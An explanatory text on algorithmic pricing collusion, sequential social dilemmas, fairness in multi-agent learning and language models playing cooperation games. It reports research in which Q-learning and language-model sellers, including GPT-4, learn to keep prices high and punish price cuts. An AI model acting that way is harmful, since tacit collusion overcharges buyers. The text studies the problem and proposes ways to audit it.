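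If both shops raise their price from 6 to 10 euros, the 100 people who still buy pay 4 euros more each, or 400 euros in total. Another 20 people stop buying. The product was worth between 6 and 10 euros to each of them, so they lose up to 4 euros each. If their valuations are evenly spread, they lose 2 euros on average, or 40 in total. Buyers therefore lose 440 euros a day, while the shops together gain 280.

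| Euros per day | Both charge 10 | One charges 10 | Both charge 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops' joint profit | 1,000 | 720 | 720 |
| Buyers' gain compared with a price of 10 | 0 | 440 | 440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,160 | 1,160 |

Most of the buyers' loss goes to the shops. The remaining 160 euros, which nobody gets, are what the product was worth to the 20 people who now go without it. Someone who cares more about shop owners than buyers could still prefer the high price, but only if they value a euro for a buyer less than about 64 cents for a shop owner (280/440).

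Buyers get the low price if even one seller defects, so the temptation to defect protects them. Making the sellers care about each other would remove this protection. An agent trained to maximise the two players' total, like the utilitarian agents of Tennant and colleagues, would keep its price at 10 whenever its rival did.

If the shops could choose any price, each would gain from slightly undercutting the other until the price fell close to cost, which is zero here. Economists call this Bertrand competition. In most real markets the products differ somewhat, so a small price cut attracts only some of a rival's customers, and the competitive price stays above cost.

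### What two Q-learning sellers did

Q-learners can learn to reciprocate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between sellers, this reciprocity amounts to tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the other to retaliate if it cuts its price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration that pricing programs can learn such strategies by themselves.

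In their main market, two Q-learners sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to supply. Each learner could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.92. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price gives the sellers the highest joint profit. Each learner remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 situations. It had to learn an estimate for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total, while the agents of Tennant and colleagues had to learn only eight. Each learner's reward was its own profit, and the discount factor was 0.95.

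The learners started by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less. A session ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. They measured the results by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. For the two shops, the formula is (profit − 360)/140. Across the 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings that the researchers tested, the profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%, and profits were about 44% above the competitive level.

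To find out why neither learner cut its price, the researchers forced one to do so for a single round and then let both follow the strategies they had learned. The other learner responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second learner dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then gradually recovered, and the punishment was usually over after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically lowering the first learner's discounted profits by 3 to 4%.

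None of the learners used grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that under grim trigger, a chance price cut during experimentation would have started a long price war, whereas strategies that return to high prices survive such cuts.

Collusion also largely disappeared when it could not be profitable. Learners without memory can't punish a price cut, and their profit gain was small. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. More competitors also reduced the gain, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the two products were perfect substitutes, as in the example of the shops, the gain was still more than 77%.

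### Slow learning and simple markets

With average settings, the learners needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train their programs in simulations before using them.

One problem with training in advance is that learners become used to a particular opponent. When the researchers paired them with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Faster learning methods may also reduce the training needed. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes Q-learners with neural networks that colluded sooner than classical Q-learners but earned lower profits in the end.

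Whether the result applies to the software firms use is less clear. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and that Q-learners which experiment enough do not collude. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), the outcome can depend on details of how the program updates its estimates. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that competitive pricing replaces collusion when the programs' experiments favour low prices.

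The simulated markets were also simple. Calvano and colleagues added complications such as fluctuating demand and unequal costs, but only one at a time. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random, which brought the profit gain below 60% and made many price cuts profitable. The researchers did not test lasting changes in one seller's costs. If such changes were possible, a rival who saw a price cut would have to guess whether the seller had lower costs or was trying to take the rival's customers, much as Williams had to guess what Alchian meant by defecting.

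Other features of a market can reverse the effect. Sellers on online marketplaces also bid for advertising space, and *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms set both prices and bids.

### Punishment or poor learning

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because two programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) discusses the distinction between "genuine" collusion, which relies on rewards and punishments, and "spurious" collusion, which does not. It also proves that Q-learners can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, without ever learning the value of undercutting their rivals.

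Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that the collusion in their experiments was mostly genuine. In about half the sessions, each learner's strategy was a best response to the other's, and on average the learners earned only about 0.2% less than they could have against the same opponent. Settings that led to harsher punishments also tended to produce higher profits.

Elsewhere, poor learning seems the better explanation for high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller takes all the buyers. One of them, UCB, favours prices that might still prove profitable. It learns only from its own profits, not from the rival's price, so it has no rule for punishing a price cut. Two UCB programs still kept prices close to the maximum. After 10 million rounds,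 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices.

Two sellers' pricing programs can keep prices high because each seller's program would punish a price cut by the other, or because the programs have overlooked a profitable cut. Buyers pay the same high price in either case, but the reason affects how long it lasts. A seller can gain by replacing a program that has overlooked a profitable cut, but better software does not help if the rival would punish the cut.

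### Petrol stations in Germany

Programs already set many real prices. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 bestselling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how pricing software affected competition among German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017.

The stations did not disclose whether they used such software, so the researchers inferred it from their behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain that the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and in how it responded to competitors, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four patterns changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met this test.

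Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to local conditions. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Assad and colleagues found that margins increased only at stations with a local competitor. If pricing algorithms had raised margins by forecasting demand better, without reducing competition, stations with no local competitor should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms, by almost 40% relative to similar markets where none had. After adopting, these stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely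 to follow a price increase.

This looks much like the punishment in the simulations, but Clark and Ershov could not show what the programs had learned. They also did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier, whose software might have coordinated the stations by pooling their data. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any firm in the study.

### Language models as sellers

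Language models don't need a training period for each market, which weakens the objection about slow learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

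The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 in the last 50 rounds with the version that mentioned undercutting. The version that repeated the profit goal led to considerably higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum. A shop owner could easily choose this more harmful wording without intending to collude.

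The models often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers reran early rounds with the notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the models' prices, while sentences about undercutting lowered them.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the wording that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.79. Profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which is half the Q-learners' gain.

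These pairs used the same model with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit and "short-sighted" ones to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
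| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learner | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, which suggests that results from identical pairs may exaggerate the danger. But a variety of pricing programs is not a dependable safeguard. Differences in model size did not help buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when each seller had a different version of the instructions, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* concludes that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion.

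How a firm sets up the model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in their market for identical products. In the first, each model received the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. Prices stayed high, and buyers got 15% of the total gain from trade. In the second, each model received only a summary of its own results and set, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to charge each price. Prices fell almost to the competitive level, and buyers got 95% of the gain.

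In a separate market with differentiated products, the researchers changed these features one at a time. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price increase, while changing the format in which the model gave its prices made little difference. But hiding prices did not always protect buyers. In one run, a model that was shown every price competed with one that was shown only its own results. The second model learned to charge high prices while staying below the first. It took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds, and prices stayed well above the competitive level.

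Sellers may have reason to adopt language models even without collusion. Against four standard learning programs, the models in the second set-up earned 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting programs that adapted more slowly.

### The law in late 2026

The US Justice Department holds that existing antitrust law applies fully to pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, reports that a senior official, Daniel Glad, told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. Glad had already said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May speech, which Fish and colleagues quote.

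The main cases concern competitors that use the same software. RealPage sells pricing software to landlords, and the Justice Department's case against it focuses on data sharing between competitors. According to Morrison Foerster, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026. A federal court also let a group of state attorneys general proceed with their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

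On 29 July 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on a similar complaint by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, describes the case. The guests allege that the hotels fed private data on room rates and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court found the price-fixing allegation plausible but did not decide whether the hotels had broken the law. It also noted that using an algorithm is not anticompetitive in itself.

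Two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high are harder to prosecute, because they have not made an agreement or shared private data. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries. The RealPage and Rainmaker cases do not settle whether it would, because they involve sellers that used the same software supplier.

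Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspect programs and test them in simulated markets, which they cannot do with human managers. Bichler and colleagues would test the whole set-up, including what the program can see and which competitors it faces, because the same language model can produce either competitive or high prices depending on these conditions.

### Whose welfare counts

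Anyone who uses a two-player table to judge an outcome has to say whose welfare counts. Adding up the payoffs is reasonable for two flatmates if nobody else uses the flat. In the trenches, a truce spared both battalions, but the generals on each side considered it a failure. If Tucker's two prisoners are guilty, they cooperate with each other by hiding a crime.

Two medical students competing for the top grade face the same problem. Suppose the higher grade is worth 4 points, a tie is worth 2 points to each, and the lower grade is worth nothing. A student who doesn't study also gets 1 point for the free evenings. If neither studies, each gets 2 + 1 = 3. If only one studies, that student gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both study, each gets 2. These are the same payoffs as in Ada and Ben's Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating now means not studying.

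The two students' joint payoff is 6 if neither studies, 5 if one does and 4 if both do. Suppose that each student who studies becomes a better doctor, which is worth 3 points to future patients. With the patients included, the totals are 6, 8 and 10. Mutual defection, where both students study, has the highest total whenever the benefit to patients is more than 1 point per student.

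## Apple gathering and pack hunting: two different situations behind one table

In all the payoff tables so far, cooperating and defecting are single moves that any player can make perfectly on the first attempt. Ada can clean or go out, for example, and a shop can charge 10 euros or 6. Many real choices also take skill to carry out. A hunter who has decided to cooperate still has to find the other hunters and reach the prey at the right moment.

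In 2017, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published the founding study of sequential social dilemmas. They defined these as games in which players act over time and space and the long-run results of cooperating and defecting, put in a table, form a social dilemma. They built two worlds that can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that giving the agents larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two worlds.

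### Two worlds on a grid

In both worlds, two players move around a grid for 1,000 steps. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It sees only the part of the grid in front of it and to its sides.

In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 point and grows back some time after a player collects it. Hitting the other player twice with a beam removes that player from the game for a while. This earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. A player who leaves its rival alone is cooperating, and one who often tries to remove it is defecting.

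In Wolfpack, the players are two wolves chasing prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance gets points, and gets more if both are there. The idea is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. Cooperating means hunting together, and defecting means hunting alone.

The agents learned independently, and each received only its own points. They used Q-learning, but a grid world has too many situations to list an estimate for each, so each agent had a small neural network that estimated the value of every action from what the agent could see. The agents acted at random at first, then gradually less often, until they did so 10% of the time.

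After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired often if apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less if apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the wolves could share it from further apart. Some pairs cooperated by meeting first and then hunting, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

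### From a world to a table

Neither world comes with a payoff table. Leibo and colleagues recovered one as follows:

1. They trained agents under different conditions. In Gathering, some had plentiful apples and brief removals, and others had scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, they varied the bonus and the distance.
2. They labelled the resulting policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, much like a strategy in a repeated game. Policies from the conditions that favoured peace or joint hunting counted as cooperative, and those from the opposite conditions as defecting.
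3. They chose a version of the world to examine and had the policies play in it: two cooperative ones, one of each, and two defecting ones.
4. They averaged the points over many episodes, until the averages settled. This gave them R, S, T and P.
5. They checked whether these numbers met the four conditions for a social dilemma.

Suppose two peaceful agents collect 30 apples each, two aggressive agents collect 20 each, and an aggressive agent paired with a peaceful one collects 40 and leaves it 10. These are the payoffs of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma multiplied by ten. Greed is the chance to collect more apples while the rival is away. Fear arises because two aggressive agents typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

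The researchers repeated the procedure for many versions of each world. Some versions contained no dilemma. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunts.

### What larger networks learned

Leibo and colleagues then compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks. Those with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a short account for general readers, adds that in Gathering the agents with larger networks were more aggressive at every level of apple scarcity.

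This happened because a different skill was difficult in each world. In apple gathering, aggression was harder because the player had to line up a shot at a moving target, while a peaceful gatherer could mostly ignore its rival and walk to the nearest apple. In pack hunting, cooperation was harder because a wolf had to coordinate with its partner, while a lone wolf could ignore it. In each case, the larger network was better at learning the behaviour that depended on the other player.

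Agents may stay peaceful because shooting accurately is hard to learn. Suppose that in the Gathering example an aggressive agent loses 10 apples because of the time it spends aiming, and gains 20 if all its shots hit a peaceful rival. If a share h of its shots hit, it collects 30 − 10 + 20h = 20 + 20h apples. This is more than the 30 it would collect by staying peaceful only if h is above 1/2. An agent that hits with a quarter of its shots gets 25, so it may give up shooting before it learns to aim.

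Changing the payoffs does not fully capture the difficulty of aiming. Suppose we subtract 12 apples from T and P to account for it, so that T drops from 40 to 28 and P from 20 to 8. Cooperation is then dominant, and the table correctly predicts that a clumsy agent will be peaceful. But an agent that has learned to aim still collects 40 apples, and the table wrongly predicts that it will be peaceful too. We could use a separate table for each level of skill, but we still would not know which level a particular agent will reach. That depends on how the agent learns and what the behaviour requires, which the four payoffs do not include.

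Two other properties of the agents each affected defection in the same direction in both worlds. Agents that put more weight on future rewards defected more, although in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma concern for the future is what makes cooperation possible. In Gathering, this is probably because aiming takes time now and the extra apples come later. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even far-sighted agents had no reason to shoot. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store gave gatherers more chance to learn to dodge the beam and wolves more chance to learn to coordinate.

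### What the table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues give five reasons why a table with two choices is a poor description of real dilemmas, and their worlds illustrate each one. The choice takes time, because a gatherer has to approach, turn and fire before it gains anything. Cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single act, because a step towards the other player may be the start of an attack or just the shortest way to an apple. Cooperation also comes in degrees, since an agent can fire once in an episode or constantly.

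The players' choices are only roughly simultaneous. A wolf that sees its partner coming can wait for it, and a gatherer that sees its rival turn toward it can step out of the line of fire. Each player also has only partial information, so it can't tell whether a rival out of view is collecting apples or preparing to shoot.

The theory of repeated games can include some of this, such as reactions to earlier moves, but it usually assumes that players know how to carry out their choice. In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents have to learn whether to cooperate while also learning how, and a bad partner can make learning how harder. A wolf can't easily learn to hunt in a pair if the other wolf always runs off alone. Both cooperating and defecting may also need coordination. In a narrow corridor, for example, you have to stand aside at the right moment to let someone through and be in the right place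 to block them.

### Is the simpler model good enough?

Leibo and colleagues accept that if both models led to the same conclusions, we should prefer the simpler one. Their case for the more realistic model therefore depends on network size having opposite effects in the two games.

REINS's *deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, calls the result unsurprising because whether it is better to cooperate obviously depends on the game. "I am surprised that they are surprised", it says. Someone who studied the rules of the two games might guess the result, but they couldn't guess it from the payoff tables alone, which are identical. The post also gets the result backwards, reporting that more complex strategies led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, so the result may be less obvious than the post claims.

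A better objection is that the comparison did not hold the payoff table fixed. The researchers tested network size across a range of apple supplies and hunting bonuses, and Wolfpack produces different kinds of dilemma at different settings, so part of the contrast might come from differences in payoffs. Comparing only versions of the two worlds with nearly the same R, S, T and P would have been a stricter test.

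The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. Leibo and colleagues' formal definition uses a measure such as how often an agent fires. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above another count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. They acknowledge that they had to do this because cooperation comes in degrees. The choice of which policies to call cooperative can affect which game they find. In the Gathering example, suppose we also count agents as cooperative if they shoot back when attacked. Against an aggressive agent, such a cooperator might collect 21 apples instead of 10, while the aggressor's total drops from 40 to 35. S is then greater than P, so there is no fear, and the same world is now a game of Chicken.

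*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nine such worlds, classifies agents by their training reward instead of by behavioural thresholds. It treats agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors, then plots what each type earns as the number of cooperators changes. In one world, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and, when two meet, receive payoffs from a Prisoner's Dilemma table based on what they hold. Although that table is built into the rules, the results showed mainly greed, without the clear fear that a Prisoner's Dilemma should also have. So the table in a world's rules may not be the one that describes the choice between policies.

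Labelling agents by what they were trained to maximise has its own weakness, because they may not be good at it. *SocialJax* also includes tests in which each agent's reward gave a certain weight to the reward of every other agent. At a weight of 0, agents cared only about themselves, and at 1 they all maximised the total. The table shows the average returns in three of the worlds:

| Weight on each other agent's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
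|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In the three standard payoff tables, any weight above 1/2 makes cooperation dominant, and raising it further does no harm. But in Clean Up, where someone has to clean the river, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the return by almost half. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and may be rewarded while doing nothing. The agents had an incentive to cooperate but did it badly because it was hard to learn, which supports Leibo and colleagues' broader point with a different experiment.

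### When the players are unequal

The two players in Gathering have the same abilities and get the same reward for an apple, and the two wolves have the same abilities and share equally in the reward for a capture. People often, but not always, rate their daily interactions as equal in power, and treating players equally can have perverse effects when they differ.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first-time offender gets one year and the repeat offender gets six. If only the repeat offender defects, the first-time offender gets three years and the repeat offender gets five. Defecting reduces the gap from five years to two, so a repeat offender who wanted equal sentences would have a reason to defect. Alchian had a similar reason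 in the RAND experiment.

Their solution is to measure how well each player does within their own range of possible results:

(result − worst result) / (best result − worst result).

The repeat offender's sentence can range from five to eight years, so six years scores 2/3. The first-time offender's can range from zero to three, so one year also scores 2/3. The two players' outcomes under mutual cooperation now count as equal. If only the repeat offender defects, the repeat offender scores 1 and the first-time offender scores 0, which correctly reflects who exploited whom.

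Demir and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds. One was a version of Commons Harvest, the orchard game, in which ten agents could also remove one another with a beam. Half the agents got 0.5 points per apple and the other half got 1.5. The researchers first used existing methods that reduce an agent's reward when its recent points differ from other agents'. Under one method, called inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so heavy that the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Under another, the low-reward agents appeared to target the high-reward ones with their beams, which narrowed the gap in points.

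The new method compared agents' positions within their own ranges and put more social pressure on the advantaged ones. It also needed no central record of everyone's rewards, because agents learned how others were doing from the agents they could see. With these changes, the low-paid agents no longer singled out the high-paid ones.

Another test used Coins, a game in which two agents each have a colour and can pick up any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour harms the other agent. One agent got 1.5 points for each coin it took and lost 3 when the other took a coin of its colour. The second agent got 0.5 and lost 1. If each agent collects half of each colour, a coin brings its collector 1 point on average, and for half the coins the other agent loses an average of 2, so the pair gain nothing overall. Selfish learners ended up with an average return of zero. With the new version of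 inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

This standard of fairness accepts the initial inequality. An agent that gets three times as much per apple may keep all of it if it doesn't exploit anyone. In the grid worlds, the method also bases each agent's range on the results that agent has had so far. An agent that others have always exploited has a low best result, so it can seem to be doing well even when it gets very little. The researchers set the extra pressure on advantaged agents by hand, though they suggest agents could learn it.

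### Building fairness into the objective

Maximising the total can also lead to very unequal results, because one agent's gain makes up for another's loss. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replaced the sum of the agents' returns with the sum of their logarithms, an objective known as proportional fairness. An extra apple then counts ten times as much for an agent with 2 apples as for one with 20.

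They also worked out what this means for the basic payoff tables. Suppose Ada maximises the logarithm of her own payoff plus w times the logarithm of Ben's, and he does the same. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if w is at least

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S),

or at any w if T is no higher than R. For the standard tables, the threshold is about 0.26 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.32 in Chicken and 0 in the Stag Hunt. With ordinary payoffs, it is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Less concern for the other player is therefore enough, but the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 point to every cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which changes nothing for ordinary payoffs, raises the threshold from 0.26 to 0.32.

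Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up. By the end, agents with the fair objective collected about 120 apples per episode, shared fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the ordinary total collected about 40, and two of the seven took nearly all the apples while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, was near 0.8.

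The fair objective also produced a larger total than the objective designed to maximise the total. As in *SocialJax*, this is probably because agents rewarded for everyone's apples had trouble learning what they themselves should do. But training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 40 million in Gathering, so the total-maximising agents might have improved with more training. When the researchers varied how much weight each agent gave the others under the fair objective, a weight of 0.7 worked better than full weight.

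Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, change the learning rule instead. Each agent works out which change in its policy would most increase its own return, and which would most increase the group's average. If the two conflict, it chooses the change that favours whichever return is currently lower, but removes the part that would reduce the other. Suppose an agent can adjust two features of its policy, and its own return improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the group's in the direction (−1, 1). If the agent is worse off than average, it moves in the direction (0.5, 0.5), which raises its own return and, for a small step, leaves the group's unchanged.

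Kim and Sycara prove that under certain conditions neither return falls and the gap between them closes. They report better collective results than earlier methods, with no loss of fairness, in versions of Coins, Clean Up and Harvest where some agents have an advantage. In Clean Up, for example, some agents start next to the pollution and others further away.

The method can't do much in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma. A player without memory can change only its probability of cooperating. Raising that probability lowers the player's own payoff and increases the average payoff, while lowering it does the reverse. Since any change reduces one of these payoffs, the rule leaves the probability unchanged, however unequal the players' payoffs are. An agent in Clean Up has more options, such as cleaning when it is near the river and picking apples the rest of the time.

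Kim and Sycara judge fairness only by the apples an agent collects, not by what others give it. They consider it unfair for one agent to clean all the time and live on gifts, as happened when Willis and colleagues had agents share their rewards. That seems too strict in general, because most people who clean for a living are paid by others, and whether this is fair depends largely on how much.

### One cooperator among different agents

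Agents can also be unequal because they have different skills or habits. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. To clean the river, for instance, agents had to discover which pairs of tools worked on each kind of waste. Five agents played five rounds on the same map. They could not communicate, but each kept notes from one round to the next.

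The researchers checked that these worlds were dilemmas by telling some copies of one model to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In the orchard, agents had both greed and fear as reasons to defect, because defecting always scored higher. In the river, they had only greed, as in Chicken, because a lone cleaner still scored higher than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned.

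When five different models played together at the river, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after two of the others had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than every single-model team except Claude Opus 5.5's. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

In the orchard, the same model stopped leaving apples to grow back. Its notes included the remark "Apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as teams of the less restrained models did. One agent can't save apples that four others are free to pick, although it can clean a river for everyone.

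Skill also mattered in the orchard. Apples were worth more at certain stages of ripeness, and by the fifth round teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and teams of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had each learned 76% of these values. Claude's teams were better at acting on what they had learned, picking 72% of their apples at the best stage, compared with 37% for DeepSeek's teams.

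## Language models playing social dilemma games

Language models can play a matrix game without special training, because researchers can describe the payoffs in sentences. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was playing "a decision-making game with another player" and should maximise its total points. The choices were A0 and A1, and four sentences gave the points for each combination. The model replied with a percentage for each choice, and a program chose the move at random using those percentages. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar prompt, but the choices are blue and yellow, and the model answers with a single letter. Neither prompt names the game. If the game repeats, the program copies earlier moves into each new prompt.

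Researchers then count how often the model picks the choice they regard as cooperative. This cooperation rate depends on the model, its instructions and its partners. If a prompt tells a model to maximise its own points in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, defecting is the right answer, and a cooperation rate of zero shows mainly that the model understood the payoff table and followed its instructions. The same rate under a prompt that sets no goal would be better evidence of how the model behaves by default.

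Counts of models' choices can be wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects two errors in its first version. The software had recorded default values as the models' choices, and a zero mistakenly included in the analysis had created a false result about wording.

Early results differed on how forgiving models are. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Akata and colleagues in which models cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. Fontana and colleagues, whom Tewolde's team cites, found that models were more forgiving than people.

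### Adding mechanisms to four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They had these six play one another, and copies of themselves, in four games:

- Their Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. Each payoff is 1 point lower than in Ada and Ben's version (3, 1, 4 and 2).
- In the Public Goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and all three share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point.
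- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each gains by undercutting until both charge 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

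The researchers then added mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw their last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw what each new partner had recently done. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a plan everyone knew. Under a contract, they agreed on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

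In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract makes cooperation dominant if a defector has to give a cooperator more than 1 point. Suppose the transfer is 2 points. Against a cooperator, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, the player gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

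Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, although the simpler version of reputation does so only in a weaker sense. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. Constant defection remains an equilibrium too, so the proof does not predict what the models will do.

The table shows how far average payoffs rose from the level where everyone defects (0%) to the level where everyone cooperates (100%).

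| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

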